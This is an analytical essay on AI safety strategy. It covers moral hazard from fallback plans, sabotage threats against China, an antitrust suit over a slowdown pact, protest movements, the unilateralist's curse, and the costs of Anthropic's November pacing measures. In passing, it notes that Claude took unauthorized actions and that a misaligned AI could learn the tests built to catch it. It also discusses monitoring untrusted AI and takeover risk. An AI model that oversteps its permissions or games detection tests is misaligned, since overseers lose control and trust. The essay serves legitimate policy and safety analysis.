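Some of the best experiments on this kind of moral hazard are about solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, for example by brightening clouds over the sea. It might cool the planet quickly and fairly cheaply, but it wouldn't remove greenhouse gases. Critics worry that people who hear about it will be less willing to cut emissions.

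In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. Two groups read about climate change, one with a text on solar geoengineering and the other with a text on ordinary ways to cut emissions. A third group read about racism instead. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts, and could keep the money or give it to charity.

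| | Read about geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

The geoengineering group didn't differ significantly from the group that read nothing about climate. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect on the chance of giving to the climate charity was smaller than five percentage points. Five points would be a third of the donors, so this is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

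The largest gap in the table is between 3.25 and 3.45, for people's intentions to cut their own emissions. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size, though it is one of many possible comparisons. If the gap is real, reading about geoengineering probably didn't discourage people, since those who read about it scored about the same as those who read about racism. Instead, reading about cutting emissions may have encouraged people, and the geoengineering group didn't get that encouragement. Describing a fallback may therefore reduce support for the primary plan just by leaving less of the reader's attention for it.

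Earlier experiments, as summarized by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, produced conflicting results. In 2019, Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, by an amount that depended on how geoengineering was described. In 2021, Cherry and colleagues found that information about geoengineering increased support for a national carbon tax. Merk and colleagues found that people in a German sample also became more willing to pay for emission cuts. Fairbrother found no effect on willingness to pay taxes.

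In the largest test, Merk and Wagner showed climate messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they supported a large American environmental nonprofit. Mentioning geoengineering had little or no effect on that support, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme.

The reverse effect may occur because people who learn that scientists are considering dimming the sun conclude that climate change must be serious. A company's published plan for shutting down its own models could alarm readers in the same way and might increase support for regulation.

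But these experiments mostly studied members of the public, who gain little by neglecting the climate. A few executives and officials make most of the important decisions about AI. They benefit from moving quickly, and other people would bear most of the harm, so they are more like the owner of the insured house. So the climate results are decent evidence that publishing a fallback won't ruin public support for a treaty, but weak evidence about how companies would react.

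Officials may also overestimate moral hazard among the public. In a climate game run by Andrews and colleagues in 2022, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. An official with the same mistaken expectation might suppress a useful fallback.

### Do safeguards excuse deployment?

Some critics argue that safeguards for untrusted AI, such as monitoring and restricted access, create a moral hazard. A company might hold back a model that could be misaligned if it had no such safeguards. Once it has them, its leaders can tell regulators and themselves that the model is safe enough to use, even though nobody has solved the underlying problem.

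The usual reply is that competition will make many companies deploy the model even without safeguards. Safeguards that halve the risk from each deployment increase the total risk only if they more than double the number of deployments. A company that would have deployed six models out of ten without safeguards can't double that number, but one that would have deployed only one out of ten easily could. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for cautious companies than for reckless ones. Testing the safeguards may also show that they don't work, which would give people inside a company a concrete reason to hold a model back.

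### What a threat tells a rival

A published plan to sabotage a rival, such as AI 2040's Plan B, could spoil talks or make them more likely to succeed. Chinese officials may be reluctant to let inspectors locate their data centers if Americans are openly discussing how to attack them. But the officials may prefer a deal once they see that the alternative is sabotage.

An invented example shows how these effects compete. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to China if the United States keeps it, and 0 if the United States uses the inspections to prepare an attack. An ordinary race is worth 4, and a race in which the United States sabotages China's projects is worth 2. If the United States doesn't threaten sabotage, China signs if it thinks the chance that the United States will keep the deal is more than 67%. If the United States does threaten sabotage and China fully believes it, that chance only has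 to exceed 33%.

If publication lowers China's trust from 50% to 40%, the threat leads China to accept a deal it would otherwise have refused. But if trust falls from 70% to 30%, China refuses a deal it would have signed without the threat. A threat worded to apply only if China refuses a fair offer should damage trust less than a plan that appears to have sabotage as its real aim.

The effect also depends on who publishes the fallback. The AI Futures Project can't sabotage anything, so China can learn little from its plan about what the US government intends. China would learn much more from the same plan in a US government document, and would also have a reason to scatter or fortify its data centers, which would make the fallback less likely to work.

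However, a fallback meant to deter has to be public. A country that didn't know about the AI Futures Project's mutually assured compute destruction would have no reason to fear breaking the deal.

### The antitrust suit

If governments won't regulate AI, companies could fall back on an agreement among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, some companies learned that even discussing such an agreement in public can be legally risky.

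On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

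*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. Their evidence is almost entirely executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the plaintiffs treat this as proof of intent.

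Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The plaintiffs say they object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, not to companies asking for regulation or to one company slowing down by itself.

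The plaintiffs may lose, but even a failed suit costs money and makes lawyers more careful about what executives write. This is a problem for conditional promises between rivals, which work only if the other rivals hear them and which a plaintiff's lawyer is likely to read as offers.

Most of the experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed exempting AI companies from antitrust law but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One conceded that leaving the law alone could discourage useful cooperation. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

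One respondent doubted that officials are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

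The request for a waiver also raised suspicion about the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

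So asking for a fallback may have hurt the companies' case for regulation, their first choice. The damage is hard to measure, because President Trump was already rejecting calls for regulation and might have found another reason to do so. In November, Amodei described Anthropic's latest steps toward slowing down as voluntary and unilateral. The suit may or may not have influenced that wording, but the plaintiffs say they accept steps of this kind.

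### Getting used to a bad plan

People can also come to accept a poor plan without feeling any safer. Buck Shlegeris has said this happened to him. In a 2023 talk, he set out what he thought AI companies should do if they had to align very powerful AI soon. They would use AIs to help people check other AIs' work and test whether a model misbehaved when it seemed to have a chance to do something catastrophic.

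When he published the transcript, Shlegeris added a warning that his attitude in the talk had been far too relaxed. He thought that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, there would be a 10 to 20% chance of AI takeover. He called that risk totally unacceptable and said he had lost sight of how terrible it was.

Shlegeris gave two reasons. His estimate of the danger used to be much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates were higher still, so 10 to 20% felt low. He also saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, and left it to others to prevent a situation that bad. He realized his mistake mainly by talking to two colleagues, one of whom was developing safety standards that his plan probably couldn't meet.

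This is one person's account, but anyone who writes fallbacks could make the same mistake. A fallback is meant for bad circumstances, so its author naturally compares it with something worse. A 15% risk looks good beside a 50% risk, but readers who remember only the plan may forget that the 15% was accepted because the alternative was worse. A company could then follow the plan when it still had much safer options, and say that a safety researcher had recommended it.

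Shlegeris still expected developers to do something even riskier than his plan, and he thought it worthwhile to get them to do at least this well. He didn't conclude that he should have kept the plan to himself, but he wished he had begun the talk by saying that such a plan makes sense only in exceptionally dire circumstances and that developers should put a lot of effort into finding alternatives. He also suggested that coordination should aim for a risk of about 1%. Others who publish fallbacks could also state the risk, the circumstances that would justify it, and the level of risk they would consider acceptable.

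### Should the fallback be secret?

Keeping a fallback secret would do little to reduce moral hazard, because the executives and officials who might become careless are mostly the people who would know about it. Secrecy prevents bad signals only until someone leaks the plan. A leaked plan to sabotage a negotiating partner would probably do more damage than a published one, because the leak would also show that the plan had been hidden.

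A hidden fallback is also more likely to have faults. Larsen argues that a plan nobody has worked through concretely is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. Suppose each careful reader independently has a 5% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. At least one of ten insiders would spot it about 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 readers would spot it more than 99% of the time. Real readers share some knowledge and blind spots, but outsiders are more likely to notice what the insiders have all overlooked.

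Secrecy also makes a fallback hard to rehearse. An international shutdown would need data center operators, cloud companies and foreign governments to act together, and they can't practice a plan they don't know about. Even inside one government, secrecy can leave the most important decision-maker uninformed. The Kaiser, for example, seems not to have known that his army had dropped its eastern plan.

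Some details should stay secret, though. A misaligned AI could read a published description of the tests meant to catch it, or learn about them in training. A company could publish what failure it is preparing for, what would trigger the fallback, who decides, and what happens next, while keeping the details of its detection methods private. A few outside reviewers could check those methods and report whether they work.

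A fallback that depends on surprise is harder to divide this way. A government could announce the conditions under which it would attack a rival's data centers, but it would have to hide the targets and methods. Hardly anyone outside the government could then check whether the attack would work or whether it would start a war.

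## Do the AI safety community's strategies help or hinder one another?

A group that publishes a threat of sabotage can spoil the talks it would have preferred. Separate groups can also hinder each other unintentionally. The AI safety community includes researchers, campaigners, officials, company employees and donors, and nobody is in charge of it. Some members ask governments to halt AI development, while others take jobs at the companies developing AI.

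### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Suppose funders could split a budget evenly between two independent strategies, giving each a 30% chance of success, or spend it all on one, giving it a 40% chance. The money has diminishing returns, since the first half adds 30 percentage points to a strategy's chance of success and the second half adds only 10. Splitting the budget gives a 51% chance that at least one strategy works (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 40% from funding only one.

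The case for pursuing several strategies is stronger when they rest on different views of the world. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will be willing to act on AI. If they are, a treaty campaign has a 60% chance of working and safety work inside companies has none. If they aren't, the chances are reversed. Each strategy alone has a 30% chance, but together they have a 60% chance, because each can work in the situation where the other can't.

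People also have different strengths. A good interpretability researcher may be a terrible lobbyist, so moving everyone to the best strategy would waste a lot of skill.

But these sums assume that neither strategy affects the other's chance of success. If each cuts the other's chance from 30% to 20%, together they give only 36%, which is worse than the 40% from funding one. Splitting the money breaks even when each chance falls to about 22.5%, a loss of only 7.5 points. If only one strategy's chance falls, it can drop to about 14% before splitting stops being worthwhile. And if each raises the other's chance to 35%, the total is 58%.

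Nobody has measured these numbers for real strategies. The evidence is mostly about whether one strategy helps or harms another, and for some pairs there is hardly any.

### Public campaigns and quiet work

For years the community mostly played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Safety staff at AI companies won computing power for alignment research, and advocates in government helped bring about President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Groups such as PauseAI now campaign publicly for a halt. The writer Anton Leicht fears these campaigns will link serious organizations with protesters whom people see as cranks.

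Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The first group's aim was either moderate or radical, and so were its tactics, which varied independently of the aim. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

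Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it didn't. Willingness to act for the moderate group, such as by signing a petition, rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Both gains are small. The gain in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation, about the same as in the animal rights experiment. Radical tactics reduced support for the radical group itself, but not for climate policy in general.

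A radical aim had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This is probably the most relevant result for AI, because most groups that want a halt have a radical aim but use peaceful tactics. On this evidence, these groups have little effect on public support for the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. If opponents convinced people that the two were really one group, the moderates could lose support instead.

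Real protests have had mixed effects. In Britain, the share of the public supporting Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% around the time Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in 2022. But the disruption seems to have made people who felt little connection to moderate climate groups less supportive of climate policy.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a man said to have posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had parted with its new director of public engagement after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs, language he later said he regretted. Such distancing may work, since Simpson and colleagues expect it to strengthen the contrast that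 helps moderates. However, nobody seems to have measured how the attack affected other safety groups.

This evidence concerns public opinion, and executives may react differently. A company facing protests could listen more to its own safety staff, who now look reasonable by comparison, or it could hire fewer of them. There is slightly more evidence about politicians. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but said she couldn't act without public support. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but it fits with events at MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have turned to public outreach after decades of treating it as a distraction.

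A campaign's subject may matter as much as its tactics. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI in a randomized trial, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Campaigners could probably draw bigger crowds by talking about jobs or data centers. Leicht worries that such a movement would then stop campaigning on catastrophic risk, and that the laws it won would not address the risk the inside advocates were working on.

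### Pressure on China and a deal with China

Export controls and sabotage are meant to keep China behind, while a deal needs China's cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, players who feared falling behind wanted to counter China's project, while players who stressed safety wanted an entente. A president would therefore probably hear arguments for both strategies, but we can't tell from the exercises whether pursuing one would wreck the other.

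Export controls are easier to reconcile with a deal than sabotage is. Officials who enforce them have to find out where advanced chips are, and so would a treaty's inspectors. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese concessions. But they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder for outsiders to count. A government that has just lost a data center to sabotage is unlikely to let in the saboteur's inspectors. If governments want to keep both strategies available, they should at least hold off on sabotage until talks have failed.

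### Openness, secrecy and acting alone

The AI Futures Project wants AI research to be public under Plan A, but a company that hopes to use its lead for safety work needs secrecy, because the lead shrinks when rivals can read its research. There is little evidence about which approach is safer. But secrecy is harder to achieve than openness, because a single person who knows an algorithm can publish it.

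Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze situations like this. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, somebody may still overestimate its value and go ahead. Let V be the true value, N the number of people, and F(x) the chance that one person's error is below x. Then

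chance that somebody acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though each person's own chance is still 16%.

In the late 1970s, for example, staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. The four governments thought to know the secret had each decided to keep it. The unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking an action. If a treaty needs every country to ratify it, the country with the gloomiest estimate of its value can block it for all of them.

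People can allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, each person should act only if they estimate the step's value at above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. They can also talk first, take a vote or defer to an existing institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause lasted until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

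*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse affects only people who fail to make such allowances. That's correct, but most people seem to fail to make them. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome held some of them back, and this reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

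Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a rule of following the majority would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. An employee who finds that an AI company is hiding a danger could likewise ask what the people exposed to it would want, as well as what their colleagues think.

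The unilateralist's curse is a minor concern for most of what safety groups do. A weak research project or a dull protest can fail without committing other groups to anything. Consulting other groups is worth the trouble when a step is hard to undo, such as publishing a much more efficient way to train AI.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, and so bring dangerous systems closer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Safety researchers had helped develop that training method, which made models better behaved in some ways but also much easier to sell. Its effect on the field's pace is hard to estimate, because somebody else might soon have developed it anyway.

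Warnings can have the same effect. Transformer notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the danger widely known, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something had gone wrong.

Another worry is "safetywashing", in which companies point to their safety research while building more powerful models. As with faster progress, the evidence is mostly examples and suspicion. The side effects also depend on the kind of research. A method that makes models follow instructions better also improves the product, whereas a method for checking whether a foreign data center is training a model has few commercial uses.

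### Work that serves several plans

That makes verification research one of the better additions to a portfolio. Plan A, an indefinite halt and threats of sabotage all depend on knowing how other countries are using their chips. In a discussion of Plan A on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader who leans toward a halt recommended MIRI's 2024 paper on verifying international agreements, a small example of how supporters of a halt and of Plan A can use each other's work. But verification can also make all of these plans less popular. Another reader found two governments monitoring all computing at least as frightening as superintelligence.

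Domestic regulation could help bring about a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. This approach has a partial precedent. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers later supported international limits, partly because they didn't want to face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

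Lifland's estimates imply that if regulation at home (C+) had a one-in-four chance of turning into Plan A, its chance of avoiding misaligned takeover would rise from 45% to about 52% (0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 72), slightly above the figure for sabotaging China. The gain may be smaller, because Lifland's 45% could already include some cases where C+ turns into Plan A.

### Where the money goes

Funding figures are patchy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Individual cases suggest that research gets much more money than campaigning. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one technical research group in 2025. PauseAI, a campaign group, says it has spent $600,000 since 2023, about a fiftieth of that amount, though FAR.AI's commitments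 may cover several years.

Funding within technical research is concentrated too. Open Philanthropy made $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, and 68% of that, about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks, according to figures relayed by Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. Good counts of staff are even scarcer than good funding figures. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* says that almost no major safety organization has done any activism or coalition-building. By contrast, Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors AI development, has reported raising more than $75 million.

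If returns diminish as a group's funding grows, another million dollars would probably change more at PauseAI than at FAR.AI. But some donors may be holding back because they expect public campaigns to do harm, and the unilateralist's curse gives a lone donor reason to find out why the others declined. The same few donors also support many of the groups, so a portfolio that looks diverse could depend heavily on one grant-maker's judgment. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for example, is one of FAR.AI's main supporters.

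### One plan or common ground?

Some strategies achieve almost nothing until enough people support them, and this is the best argument for concentrating on one plan. Suppose a treaty campaign has a 40% chance of success with the whole field behind it but only 5% with half. Two rival campaigns, each with half the field, would have less than a 10% chance between them. Politicians who hear several incompatible plans from people who agree about the danger may also conclude that they can wait to act.

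Treaties probably do work like this, but most research doesn't. The field also has no way to choose a single plan. Supporters of Plan A and of a halt still disagree, and picking a winner now would mean relying entirely on contested guesses. It would be easier for organizations to unite behind steps that both plans need, such as locating the world's AI chips, while each stays committed to its own plan.

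Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that varied tactics worked for the climate movement because its factions shared the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such common goal.

In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful agency and a global security system stable enough to let them build that way of living. Each depends on the other. In an introduction to the paper for Fudan University in Shanghai, Yuan (2026) emphasizes its claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

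A Chinese university's interest in translating the paper is encouraging, but the paper's goal is broad enough for almost every camp to claim. Supporters of a race will say that losing to China would end American self-determination, while supporters of a halt will say that building superintelligence would end self-determination for everyone. The paper's emphasis on keeping options open may be more useful for judging particular actions. A protest or a new safety method rarely stops others from trying something different, but an attack on a Chinese data center could rule out a treaty for years.

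## What does hedging cost, and when is it worth the price?

Preparing a fallback usually takes resources from the primary plan. A company that is three months ahead loses its lead if it spends more than three months on precautions. Safeguards also need compute, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to what the company uses. Few people know how to audit a frontier model, so assigning some of them to a second plan leaves fewer for the first. Governments need money for inspectors and stockpiles, and if precautions delay better AI, patients wait longer for medicines it might discover. Officials also have limited time, so rehearsing a shutdown leaves them less time to negotiate a treaty that might make the shutdown unnecessary.

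### The break-even price

Preparing a fallback can weaken the primary plan just as carelessness can, so the same limit applies to both. If preparation lowers the primary plan's chance of working from p to p − c, the overall chance of success becomes (p − c) + (1 − p + c) × d × r, where d is again the chance of noticing a failure in time and r the chance that the fallback then works. This beats p, the chance with no fallback, only if

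c < (1 − p) × d × r ÷ (1 − d × r)

With the earlier illustrative numbers (p = 0.6, d = 0.5 and r = 0.4), the limit is again ten percentage points. The fallback would add only eight points if it took nothing from the main plan, but it also rescues a fifth of the extra failures it causes, which raises the limit to ten. If people relax because a backup exists and this lowers the main plan's chance of success by four points, diverting staff, compute and time to the fallback can lower it by only six more before the total reaches the limit.

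A planner still has to estimate how many percentage points each month or engineer adds to the primary plan's chance of success. Suppose each month of a company's lead adds five points if used for safety work. Using two months to prepare a fallback then lowers that chance by ten points, which is as much as the fallback adds, so it isn't worth preparing. A fallback that takes two weeks lowers it by only about 2.5 points. If the primary plan were 90% likely to work, the fallback would add only 2.5 points, so even two weeks of preparation would just break even.

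Some preparation takes nothing away from the primary plan. A donor who would never have funded an AI company can fund treaty research without slowing the company down. Better security against theft may even help the primary plan, since it is useful whichever plan people end up following.

### Paying to decide later

Waiting can itself be a hedge. In an example with invented numbers, a company can train a risky model now or wait six months for the results of a safety study. The model has an 80% chance of being safe, which would be worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing 300 in damage. Training now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average.

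If the company waits, it will learn which kind of model it has and train only a safe one. The delay lowers the benefit to 90, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Deciding with better information adds 60 and the delay subtracts 8, so waiting leaves the company 52 ahead.

Most of that gain depends on how many dangerous models the study catches. If it catches only half, waiting is worth 42. If it catches none, waiting is worth 12, and the company should have trained straight away.

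The other danger is that the company loses the choice while it waits. If a careless rival trained a similar model first, the outcome would be worth −40 on average. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 46% with a perfect study, or about 27% with the study that catches half of dangerous models. Leicht (2026) raises a related objection to pauses in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, arguing that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder.

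Planners may have less time than they assumed. METR estimated this fall that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts earlier. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. If they are right, a two-year study started today would finish too late to inform the decision. A general slowdown is worth more than one company's wait partly because it gives everyone more time.

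### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic's announcements of November 30 are the nearest thing to a hedge with a published price. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the measures, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments:

- **Pretraining:** Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest.
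- **Staff:** Dozens of technical people had already left the main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including some of the most senior capability leads.
- **Releases:** The company will not generally release new frontier models until its filters for misuse improve.
- **Waiting period:** When Anthropic trains a model that pushes the frontier forward, its capability researchers must wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. Safety and security teams can use it at once.
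- **Security:** The most sensitive models run on restricted computing clusters, and the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The staff moves continue an earlier shift. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before resuming feature work, a clearer condition than the one for the training delay. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

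Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company loses ground only if its rivals keep moving, and Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Investors didn't seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though the company had been public for less than two weeks and one day's price is weak evidence.

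The 14-day wait is a small version of a speed limit that Amodei wants in law, a wait of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen. Amodei describes a broad range of ways AI can help improve AI. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have done at companies for years. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human understanding what it was doing. The longer wait is meant to draw a line between the two.

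Delaying internal deployment for safety testing is most burdensome when a company urgently needs its newest model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a minimum wait of 10 days that might rise to 90, with an exemption for emergencies. For example, an auditor could let a developer use a newly patched model against a harmful one that was already doing damage.

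### Six weeks or three days?

Lifland and the AI Futures Project modeled how much the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days, which they think is slightly too low.

The figure is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and data for six weeks, so the delayed run will presumably start from better methods than it would have had in November. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the group's model. If the company kept to it throughout the period when AIs take over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later.

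Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both delays are much shorter than that.

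Other commenters on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, discussed Anthropic's motives. One asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. A third thought critics were overlooking the staff moves, which are a sacrifice even if no pretraining was planned for those weeks.

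Calendar time also doesn't capture all the benefits of the delay. Anthropic wants the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and a better-protected model could be worth the wait even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a fairer complaint about the companies' earlier pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

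### Other published prices

The AI Futures Project's own proposal is much more demanding. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

A company that cut capability research would use the freed compute for other work. In one illustration of a milder cut, capability research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, misuse filters from 4% to 11%, and safety and other non-capability research from 4% to 11%. If customers want the extra capacity, the company might earn more in the short run, and it would mainly be giving up its position in the race.

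| Measure | What developers give up | Projected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Six weeks on one model | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new model for capability research | Superintelligence 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Two months' use of each new model for capability research | Superintelligence 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
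| 15% compute cap | About three-quarters of the compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion about a year later (Larsen and Dean) |

The compute cap has a larger effect because researchers can't easily replace the compute they lose, whereas a deployment lag leaves them with a model nearly as good. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long term.

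A cap also requires verification. Companies would log every job on their chips, publish how they had divided their compute (perhaps every two weeks), and let an outside auditor check the records. These disclosures would also help settle whether a pause like Anthropic's was real. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. The 6% figure describes the accuracy of verification, but a treaty budget would also have to include the price of the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

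Several plans don't seem to give any figure for what their hedges would cost, including Google DeepMind's two lines of defense, *Superintelligence Strategy*, and AGI Rideout (at least in RAND's summary). Anthropic's bumpers paper warns that alignment could be slow and expensive but doesn't say how slow or expensive. Supporters of a halt are more open about its largest drawback, the delay, which is 20 years in *A Narrow Path* and possibly decades in the work of MIRI's team.

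### The case that hedging costs too much

People who oppose delaying AI often start with its benefits. Amodei cites benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction as one reason not to pause, but he doesn't estimate their size.

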